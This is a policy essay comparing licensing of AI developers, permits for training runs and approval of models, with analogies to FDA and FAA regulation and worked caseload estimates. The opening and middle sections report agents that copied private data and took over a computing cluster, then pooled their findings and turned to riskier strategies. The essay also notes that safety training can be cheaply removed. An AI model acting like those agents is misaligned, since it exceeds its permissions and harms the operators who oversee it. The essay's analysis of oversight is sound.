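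Officials who clear a model for public release also learn little about how it will behave under other conditions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol publicly on July 9. Within days, agents running that model in OpenAI's tests had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents lacked many of the safeguards in customers' versions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

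A license could also specify who investigates. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, examined the agents' behavior, but Greenblatt notes that OpenAI limited their review to July 7 to 13. That left out the first messages in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster on July 19. A licensing authority could set the scope itself.

### Updates to an approved model

Under licensing, a developer can update its models without asking anyone. Under a permit system, an update needs a permit only if it uses enough computing power. Updates are harder to handle under model approval, because somebody must decide which ones need a new approval.

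Drug law sorts changes to an approved drug by how likely they are to do harm. Under the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), a change with a substantial potential to make a drug less safe or effective needs the FDA's approval before the company can sell the changed product. Most changes to the formula fall into this group, as do changes that may affect sterility.

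For a change with moderate potential, the company files an explanation and can start selling after 30 days. It must wait longer if the FDA says within those 30 days that the change needs approval or that information is missing. The company describes changes with minimal potential, such as removing an ingredient that only adds color, in its next annual report.

Some changes can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the filing. A company that learns of a new side effect can add a warning to the label that day, because waiting for permission would leave patients less well informed. If the FDA later rejects a manufacturing change already made, it can order the company to stop distributing the affected product. Therefore, only the changes in the group with substantial potential for harm need FDA approval before the company makes them.

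#### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices that use AI posed a further problem, because their makers expect to retrain them repeatedly. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

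In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommended that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a retrained device misses a performance target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and selling a device that departs from its plan is generally unlawful.

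One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's maker updated the program under such a plan. The update had to meet the original device's targets for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. The maker also had to check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

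The fixed targets are important because small losses add up. Suppose a plan for a chatbot required only that no monthly update lower the refusal rate for dangerous requests by more than half a percentage point. A model that began by refusing 99% of these requests could comply with the plan at every update and still refuse only 87% after two years, letting through 13 times as many as at the start.

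Many manufacturers bring new medical devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to existing ones. If the existing device has a change plan, the U.S. Code requires the applicant to compare its product with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with one that the manufacturer later changed under the plan. An AI regulator that let developers rely on a model's similarity to an approved predecessor would need the same rule.

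#### Five updates to an imaginary model

Suppose officials have approved a model called Heron, which customers use through a website. The approval lets up to 20 copies work together on one task and includes a plan to retrain Heron every month on recent news and software manuals. After each retraining, an outside evaluator must confirm that Heron still refuses at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests and that its scores on hacking and biology tests remain below fixed limits. The developer then proposes five updates.

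| Update | What the developer must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions make Heron's answers shorter | Mention it in the annual report | It has little potential to cause harm |
| A stricter filter blocks a newly discovered way to get hacking help | File an explanation and start the same day | Waiting would leave the weakness open |
| The monthly retraining passes every test | Keep the results for inspection | The approved plan covers it |
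| A compressed version runs on cheaper chips | Give 30 days' notice | It should behave the same, but compression might weaken the safeguards |
| The limit on cooperating copies rises from 20 to 2,000 | Wait for approval | The weights are the same, but the copies may be able to do much more together |

If one month's retraining raised Heron's hacking score above the limit, that update would need approval, even though the developer used the same method as before. Officials might also review the filter and ask the developer to revise it if it blocked too much. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, interrupted more harmless coding work.

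The scheme relies on the developer to sort its own updates, and the effects of changing a model are harder to predict than the effects of changing a pill's color. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their safety training. A cautious regulator would therefore require a full set of safety tests after any change to the weights, however minor the developer thinks it is.

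Change plans also suit medical devices better than chatbots. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with Canadian and British regulators, limits planned changes to the device's original intended use. Fibresolve has one narrow use, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a plan for such a model would have to limit dangerous abilities instead. There is little experience to draw on, because the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

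Even makers of conventional AI devices have been slow to adopt the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 such devices the agency authorized in 2024, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers did not use them between 2023 and 2025. The older rules for sorting drug changes are therefore a safer model, with change plans reserved for routine retraining.

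### The same weights with better tools

Heron's fifth update does not change the weights. The developer might also let the model reason for longer before answering, or connect it to better software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. Someone who regards the weights as the approved product could argue that none of this changes the product.

Running many copies of a model can by itself make a large difference. If one copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a network, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Real copies are not independent. They tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but they can also share what they discover, which raises it.

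The agents in the July incident did share their discoveries. Some searched for flaws while others looked for passwords or coordinated the work, and an agent could continue where another had stopped. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work gave the agents abilities well beyond those of any single one. It also found that most of the activity came from agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Many of those agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, so the reasoning time alone may not explain what they did. Still, a short test of one copy would have given officials a poor idea of what 1,200 copies could do in a week.

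A training permit would not apply to this case because nobody is training a model. A developer license can set rules for how the developer uses and sells its models, but the company that builds a powerful new tool around a model may be an unlicensed customer. Model approval could cover the case if it included operating limits, much as an aircraft certificate sets a maximum weight for each design. *Certified Safe*'s deployment card could state how many copies may work together, how long they may run and what kinds of tools they may use.

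Testers should then examine the model somewhat above the permitted limits, to leave a margin for error. The developer can enforce the limits on its own servers, but a customer could evade them by opening many accounts and writing a program to coordinate them, because each account would appear to comply.

Users keep finding better ways to use a model after the official tests end, so its approval should not be open-ended like a drug's. The approval could last a year, or require new tests whenever somebody demonstrates a method that substantially improves the model's performance on dangerous tasks. Officials would still lag behind the best users, but by much less than if they tested the model only once.

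### Weights that strangers modify

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train them further and pass on the result. Removing safeguards is cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 undoing the safety training of a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

None of the three permissions would do much to restrain the person who does this. A developer license binds Meta but not a student with a rented chip. A training permit would apply only if its threshold were so low that it also covered a huge number of ordinary projects. A model approval could declare every modified version unapproved, but the stranger would not apply for a new one. Under the eCFR's *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*, only the company that holds a drug's approval can apply to change it, and anyone else would have to seek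 their own approval. Inspectors can look for unapproved drugs in factories and shops, whereas a modified model can spread as a file between private computers.

Officials' last useful chance to assess a model is therefore before publication, when they can consider what strangers will be able to do with the weights as well as how the published version behaves. President Biden's 2023 executive order took this approach in defining the models whose developers had to report to the government. *Legal Considerations* explains that the definition included models that someone "could easily" alter to perform well at dangerous tasks, whatever safeguards they came with. An approval rule could require testers to spend, say, $100,000 trying to remove the safeguards and teach the model dangerous skills, and then judge the result.

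That would define the product better, but modification may become cheaper after publication, and officials have no say over weights that a developer publishes in another country.

### Weights that change hands

Theft and sale both transfer the weights to a company that officials may never have examined, but they need different rules because a buyer can apply for permission. The law can require the buyer to apply before the sale goes through.

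Suppose a licensed developer with excellent security sells an approved model's weights to a company with poor security. If the approval belongs to the model, the buyer can argue that the model is still approved. If only companies that train models need a license, the buyer doesn't need one. Any training permit covered only the training, which is finished. The sale can therefore be lawful under all three rules, even though the model no longer has the security that officials relied on.

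Older regimes have specific rules for transfers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the new owner of a drug application takes on the old owner's commitments. The select agent rules are stricter, since a laboratory needs authorization to ship a pathogen and can send it only to another registered laboratory. The stricter approach makes more sense for frontier weights because the most important conditions concern the new holder's servers and staff. Possessing the weights should require a license, as possessing anthrax does, and the rule should also cover anyone who buys the entire developer.

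Someone who steals a model's weights won't apply for authorization, so advance approval can only make theft less likely. It does so mainly through the security conditions of a developer license, which can last as long as the company keeps the weights.

Checking recipients is not enough if the weights leave the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

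### A small model that learns from a large one

In an early example of distillation, a Stanford team in 2023 fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project, Alpaca, cost less than $600. Other researchers soon found that such models mostly copied the larger model's style and gained little of its ability. Later distillation produced stronger results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, and one with 32 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on competition mathematics.

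A rough calculation shows how far such a model can be from the usual thresholds. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word fragment that models process as a unit, and producing an answer takes about two. Suppose a small company starts with an open model with 30 billion weights, which its maker trained on 10 trillion tokens. The company then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of answers from a frontier model with a trillion weights.

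| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of the small model | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

Even if the law counted every step, the total would be less than 2% of 10²⁶. The company would not need a training permit at that threshold, a model approval that used the same threshold, or a developer license that depended on spending $1 billion a year.

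Counting the frontier model's own training would bring the small model under the rule, but also a customer-service chatbot that learned from a few thousand of the frontier model's replies. A test based on abilities would be more precise. A version of California's SB 1047 from May 2024 would have covered some models below 10²⁶ operations, if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above that level. The final version dropped this test and covered new models only if their training cost more than $100 million. The European Commission can use evidence such as test scores and the number of users to designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if it falls below the EU's threshold. *Legal Considerations* sets out both laws' definitions.

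An ability test can correct the trigger for model approval, but somebody has to notice the model first. Officials can watch the few companies that rent out huge numbers of chips, but thousands of companies could carry out a small fine-tuning project. It is easier to regulate the frontier developer whose model supplies the answers. The developer's license could require it to look for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of similar questions, and to check their identities. This would slow distillation by outsiders, but it wouldn't help if the larger model's weights were public, because a company could then generate the answers on its own computers.

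### Where a better definition is enough

Advance approval works when the person about to create a risk has to apply first and has something to lose by not applying. That is still true of a developer that uses a model internally, updates it or gives it better tools, and of a company that buys weights. Lawmakers can close much of the gap in coverage in these cases by better defining what they authorize. They could regulate testing as a separate activity, define the approved model to include its safeguards and operating limits, and license possession of weights as well as training.

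Advance approval cannot stop a thief or a stranger with downloaded weights, because neither will apply for it and the authority may never learn who they are. This is true whether the government authorizes companies, training runs or models. Officials can act only earlier, through security conditions on whoever holds the weights and through the decision to publish them. Distilled models are only partly out of reach. An approval rule based on a model's abilities would cover a small distilled model that is sold openly, but a private one that its maker never discloses would escape all three kinds of authorization.

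## What each object lets a regulator see, decide and undo

Whether a government approves the developer, the training run or the model determines when officials decide. The later they decide, the more they know about the model, but the fewer harms they can still prevent.

| | Developer license | Training permit | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when officials decide | The company's security, staff, procedures and record | The plan for the run, forecasts and the security of the site | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |
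| Harms they can still prevent | Those that result from a careless company, at any stage | Theft and accidents during the run, and any harm from the finished model | Harm from releasing the model |
| Decisions a year in the example below | About 3 | 40 | 96 |
| Main expertise | Security and management audits | Training methods and forecasting | Testing for hacking, biology and loss of control |
| What revocation removes | Permission for a whole class of work | Permission to continue one run | Permission to release or keep offering one model |

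Waiting improves only some of the evidence. Officials learn much more about a model's hacking ability once the model exists, but they can check whether the company vets its staff at any time. Delaying that check until release gains them nothing and gives a disloyal employee months to copy the weights.

A regulator would also need different experts for each of the three objects. Smith wrote in 2024 that companies and universities had most of the expertise in machine learning and the federal government had too little. A licensing agency could start with contractors but would eventually need its own specialists. The shortage is least serious for developer licenses, because many people already audit the security of banks and defense contractors. For training permits, few people outside the frontier companies have experience forecasting what a very large run will produce. For model approvals,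 an agency could borrow some testers, for example from the Energy Department. Smith notes that the department already handles nuclear weapons secrets, which testers need to know to judge whether a model is revealing them.

### A caseload for eight developers

Suppose a country has eight frontier developers, licenses last three years, and each developer starts five covered training runs and makes 12 releases or major updates a year. In an average year, officials would make about three licensing decisions (8 ÷ 3), 40 training-permit decisions (8 × 5) or 96 model-approval decisions (8 × 12).

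The number of staff a regulator would need depends on how many people each review takes and for how long. Suppose a license review takes ten people 12 weeks, a permit review takes five people four weeks, and a model review takes five people eight weeks. A full-time reviewer spends 40 weeks a year on reviews and the rest on training, meetings and vacation. These figures are invented too.

| | Decisions a year | Reviewer-weeks per decision | Reviewer-weeks a year | Full-time reviewers |
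|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licenses | 2⅔ | 120 | 320 | 8 |
| Training permits | 40 | 20 | 800 | 20 |
| Model approvals | 96 | 40 | 3,840 | 96 |

Licensing would need the fewest reviewers even if these guesses were badly wrong. A license review would have to take 36 times as long as a model review, rather than the three times assumed here, for the two schemes to need the same number of reviewers.

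Licensing requires few decisions, but the agency also has to watch each company between them. If it put four resident examiners in each company, as bank supervisors do at the largest banks, it would need another 32 people. That would bring the licensing staff to 40, twice as many as the permits would need.

Model approvals could require far fewer reviewers if officials sorted updates by risk, as the FDA sorts changes to drugs. Perhaps only three of each developer's 12 releases would then need a full review. If the other nine took two reviewer-weeks each, the yearly total would be 24 × 40 + 72 × 2 = 1,104 reviewer-weeks, or about 28 reviewers instead of 96. In this example, the agency would need 68 fewer reviewers, almost as large a reduction as the 76 it would get by requiring permits instead of approvals.

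With 96 eight-week reviews a year, about 15 would be under way at once, on average. If several companies finished models in the same month, that number might rise to 25, and an agency staffed for 15 would have to miss its deadlines or do less thorough reviews.

The 96 reviewers would probably be harder to recruit than to pay. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be about $38 million, which eight frontier developers could easily pay in fees. But the reviewers would have to be able to judge a frontier model and prefer working for a government to working for one of the companies it supervises.

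### Delay and stale licenses

A slow review does more harm in a field that changes quickly. One measure of how fast AI is changing is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for the evaluation group METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

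If that trend held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

| Period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day review | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Ten-month review, the FDA's standard target for a new drug | 2.8 | 6.9 times | 185 hours |
| One-year license | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |
| Three-year license | 10 | About 1,000 times | 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work |

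A developer that waited 90 days to release a model while its rivals did not wait would fall almost a full doubling behind. If every developer waited 90 days, none would fall behind the others, but the public would get each model about three months later.

If a review took ten months, then by the time customers got a model, its developer might have another with seven times the horizon for its own use. If the law required approval only for public release, more of the danger would then come from models used inside the companies, which the law would not cover. Developers would also have more reason to keep their best models to themselves.

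A license can become outdated in the same way. Officials who license a company today can judge whether its precautions are adequate for models with a 27-hour horizon. In the last month of a three-year license, the company could be training a model with a horizon about 1,000 times as long. Even a one-year license would have to cover a tenfold increase.

The license could instead expire when the company's best model reaches four times the horizon of the best one that officials examined. At the current pace, this would happen about every seven months. The agency in the example would then make about 13 licensing decisions a year instead of three, which would take 40 reviewers instead of eight. Developers would also have a reason to understate their models' horizons, so someone else should measure them.

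These calculations depend on a trend that may not last. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, horizons would grow about 330-fold over three years instead of 1,000-fold, because small differences in doubling time compound.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those task times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore use METR's growth estimate to plan how often licenses should be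 renewed, but should be reluctant to refuse a model because its horizon was 30 hours and the limit was 27.

Doublings may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, so progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily with each doubling. Nobody can be sure that this pattern continues for tasks that would take a person years.

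Software tests with checkable answers may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) took the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compared forecasts based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an engineer for three days. It is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, much as a model can in METR's tests.

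The example shows that a review or license period that is reasonable for drugs or laboratories can be very long for AI. It is not enough to set the right length, because a longer horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous.

### Taking an authorization away

The Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" broadly enough to include developer licenses, training permits and model approvals, so its rules on revocation would apply to all three unless Congress expressly provided otherwise. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance".

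The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. For example, ATF's *Opportunity for compliance*, the regulation on explosives licenses, normally gives a license holder 15 days to respond to the notice. Officials can deny this opportunity only if they allege in the notice that the violation was willful or that the public interest requires faster action.

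Giving a developer a chance to comply makes sense when it has filed a report late or installed a weak filter, because it can correct those faults. If its weights have leaked, it can repair its servers but cannot get the copies back. In that case, officials would probably use the safety exception to suspend its license at once, and the developer could ask a court to decide whether the exception applied.

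Section 558(c) also keeps a license for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time. Established companies can therefore carry on during a delay, while new applicants have to stay out of the market. An overworked AI agency would end up extending licenses it had granted when models were much weaker, and would accidentally protect incumbents. Congress could prevent this by stating in the AI law that, while a renewal is pending, the old license covers only models up to a certain level of capability.

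#### The threat to close a company

Revoking a developer license is the most drastic of the three remedies, and so the hardest to use. It would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, perhaps including hospitals and the government's own departments. The company can foresee that the government will be reluctant to do this, and take the threat less seriously.

Boeing's recent history shows what a regulator tends to do instead. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). It put more inspectors in the factories and audited the production line, found faults in process control and parts handling, and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting them. In January, after the blowout, the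 FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX.

The FAA's list of actions does not include revoking Boeing's permission to build aircraft. The cap let the company make up to 38 MAX jets a month, and Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025 after extensive inspections.

An AI regulator could copy this limit on growth by letting a developer keep serving customers but forbidding any training run larger than its last one until the developer fixes its security. This threat is easier to believe because it would harm the company's prospects without harming its customers.

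Congress also punishes individuals through their own licenses. Federal law requires the FAA to revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about certain safety-critical systems while acting for a company that holds or seeks approval of a design. The penalty addresses a real problem, since Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency before the MAX crashes. AI researchers have no equivalent license to lose, but an AI law could bar anyone who lied in a safety case from signing another.

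#### What remains after revocation

A developer that loses its license still has the weights of all its models. If it also loses its income, it may sell the weights to pay its debts or lay off the people who guard them. A revocation order would therefore need to specify who will protect the weights or confirm their destruction, much as select agent laboratories must follow instructions for disposing of their pathogens.

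Revoking a training permit stops the run, but the latest checkpoint may already be a capable model. The permit covers only the run, so revoking it after the run has finished would have no effect on the model.

Revoking a model approval works well if customers use the model through the developer's website, because the developer can switch it off. If the weights have been published, revocation stops the developer from distributing more copies and may persuade law-abiding companies to stop using theirs, but anyone else with a copy can keep using it. The FAA could ground 171 aircraft in a day because it knew who operated each one, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model.

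*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons for regulating frontier AI. Because copies spread quickly, an approval to publish weights is in practice permanent, even if the law allows officials to revoke it. Officials should therefore ask for stronger evidence before granting one than they would for a service they could suspend. They could, for example, require the developer to offer the model through its website for six months before publishing the weights, to give users time to discover dangerous abilities that the official tests had missed.

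### How aviation divides the decision

*Certified Safe* modeled its deployment card on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, but a new airliner needs other authorizations before it can carry passengers. Under the U.S. Code and the airline rule that FAA's *Introduction to Certification* explains, the agency makes four separate findings:

- For a **type certificate**, which covers a design, the FAA must find that the aircraft performs properly and meets minimum safety standards.
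- For a **production certificate**, which covers a manufacturer, it must find that the copies will match the approved design.
- For an **airworthiness certificate**, which covers one aircraft, it must find that this aircraft matches the design and is in condition for safe operation.
- For an **air carrier operating certificate**, which covers an airline, it must find that the airline is equipped and able to operate safely.

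An airline's application for FAA certification has five phases. In the fourth, the FAA watches the applicant operate an aircraft to see whether its procedures work as well in practice as on paper. The FAA also rechecks airlines periodically after certifying them.

The panel that blew out of a Boeing aircraft in 2024 shows why approving a design is not enough. The FAA traced the problem to how the company built the aircraft, so another review of the design would not have revealed it.

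These authorizations can also replace one another. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer gets a production certificate after the agency audits its organization, factory and quality system. It can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". A manufacturer without a production certificate must present every aircraft for inspection. The FAA normally does these inspections only for the first six months after it approves a design, because it has too few inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly let a licensed developer with a proven testing program release routine updates without waiting for approval of each one.

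The FAA has tested whether it matters who makes the final inspection. In 2019, after the two MAX crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the plane and issued them itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. After both had made similar findings for eight months, the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing in July 2026 so that FAA inspectors could spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

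This is unusually direct evidence that one check was duplicating another, but Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. Similar findings could also mean that both sides were missing the same defects. Government inspection can miss defects too. The aircraft that lost its panel in 2024 left the factory while the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself.

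Not all of this carries over to AI, because every copy of a model's weights is identical and a regulator doesn't need to check each one for manufacturing defects. The filters, tools and instructions around each copy do differ, so a company that runs a model for customers is more like an airline than a factory. A government might want to authorize such a company even if it has never trained a model.

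### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a combination that includes such companies. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators, would make the government's AI testing institute an independent regulator. A panel of commissioners from both parties would run it, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it. The regulator would issue three licenses:

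| License | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that plan to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Submit detailed plans for reducing risks and shutting down a dangerous system |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers that build an application on a licensed model | Declare the purpose of the application and the sectors that will use it |

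The training threshold measures the total computation in a training run, whereas the compute threshold measures how much computation a data center can do per second. A data center exactly at the compute threshold would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to complete the smallest training run that needs a license.

The compute threshold is very low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would reach it, since each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Many universities and medium-sized companies would therefore need a license.

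A low threshold makes evasion harder. To finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days without using any licensed data center, a developer would have to combine at least 13 sites just below the threshold, and more in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. But the regulator would have to license many sites that could never train a frontier model by themselves. It could reduce this burden by asking small sites only to register and check their customers.

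The brief's training license could be a permit for a single run or a license for the developer. Applicants would describe how they intend to manage a model's development and use, but the brief does not specify whether a second run would need a second license. In the country with eight developers, the regulator could make 40 decisions a year if every run needed a license, or three if one license covered all of a developer's runs. The brief would also forbid developers to deploy a system without a robust safety case, but it has no separate license for releasing the base model after testing.

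ControlAI argues that without an application license, a company might build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for one narrow use. Approval would be automatic for an application that was substantially similar to a licensed one and involved no significant increase in capability. The regulator would need some such rule because thousands of businesses build products on frontier models. If it received 8,000 license requests a year and each took half a day to read, it would need 20 people just to read them.

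Automatic approval leaves open who judges whether a new product is similar enough to an old one. If the applicant does, anyone willing to describe a new product as an old one effectively only has to notify the regulator. If the regulator does, it has to read the applications after all. A workable compromise would be to let applicants judge similarity themselves and have the regulator check a random sample, as the review body for gain-of-function research may do.

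In an international version of the brief, ControlAI would let the regulator revoke the licenses of developers that break certain prohibitions, delete their AI systems and prosecute them. Deletion removes the weights a developer would still have after losing its license, provided no copies have left the company. The prohibitions, such as the one on systems that can escape their environment, would also apply to models too small to need a license.

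A 2024 framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King would have required reports from large users of advanced chips and notice before frontier training, but a license only for release.

### When a second authorization closes a gap

An additional authorization is worth having if officials learn something new before they grant it, if it can prevent a harm the others cannot, or if it applies to a different company. Otherwise it probably repeats an existing check.

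A model approval after a training permit passes this test, because officials can see how the finished model behaves. A compute license also passes because it applies to the data center, even though it may reveal nothing about the model. If a developer trained a model without a permit, the owner of the chips would have a duty to notice and something to lose by staying silent.

A training permit adds little to a developer license when the run is routine, because officials would be reading about the same guards and firewalls again. The agency could therefore require permits only for runs outside the limits it set in the license.

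The benefit of a second check also depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each of two reviews misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both reviews. If the second team relies on the same company report as the first, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 20%. An agency would gain more by having the second team run its own tests than by having it review the same report.

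Wrongful refusals add up as well. If each authorization wrongly refuses 10% of safe projects, and the errors are unrelated, a project that needs three authorizations has a 27% chance of being wrongly refused. If the reviews take place one after another, a 60-day wait for a permit and a 90-day wait for an approval add up to 150 days, or about 1.4 doublings at METR's current estimate. The delay would be harder on startups than on established companies with other models to sell.

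Officials can avoid much of the delay if they use one file for all the decisions. Under *Certified Safe*, they would agree on the tests during training, so they could begin testing as soon as the model was ready. This could be faster than a single approval at the end, because officials would then have to learn about the model from scratch.

Combining authorizations need not take more staff either. Suppose the agency in the caseload example licenses all eight developers, keeps four examiners at each, requires a permit for only one unusual run per developer each year, and sorts updates by risk. It would need 8 reviewers for licenses, 32 examiners, 4 reviewers for permits and 28 for model approvals, or 72 people in all. Full reviews of all 96 releases would take 96 people and would not control training. But fully reviewing every application of all three kinds would take 124 reviewers, even without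 examiners.

Permitting a training run can make it harder for a government to refuse the model's release later. A developer that spends $500 million on a permitted run will argue that officials accepted the project and cannot fairly block the result. The officials who granted the permit will also be reluctant to admit that they were wrong. A permit should therefore state that it does not guarantee approval for release, and different officials should decide whether to approve the model. They would still need the evidence from the training run, because a model that tried to evade its restrictions halfway through training may show no sign of this in its final tests.
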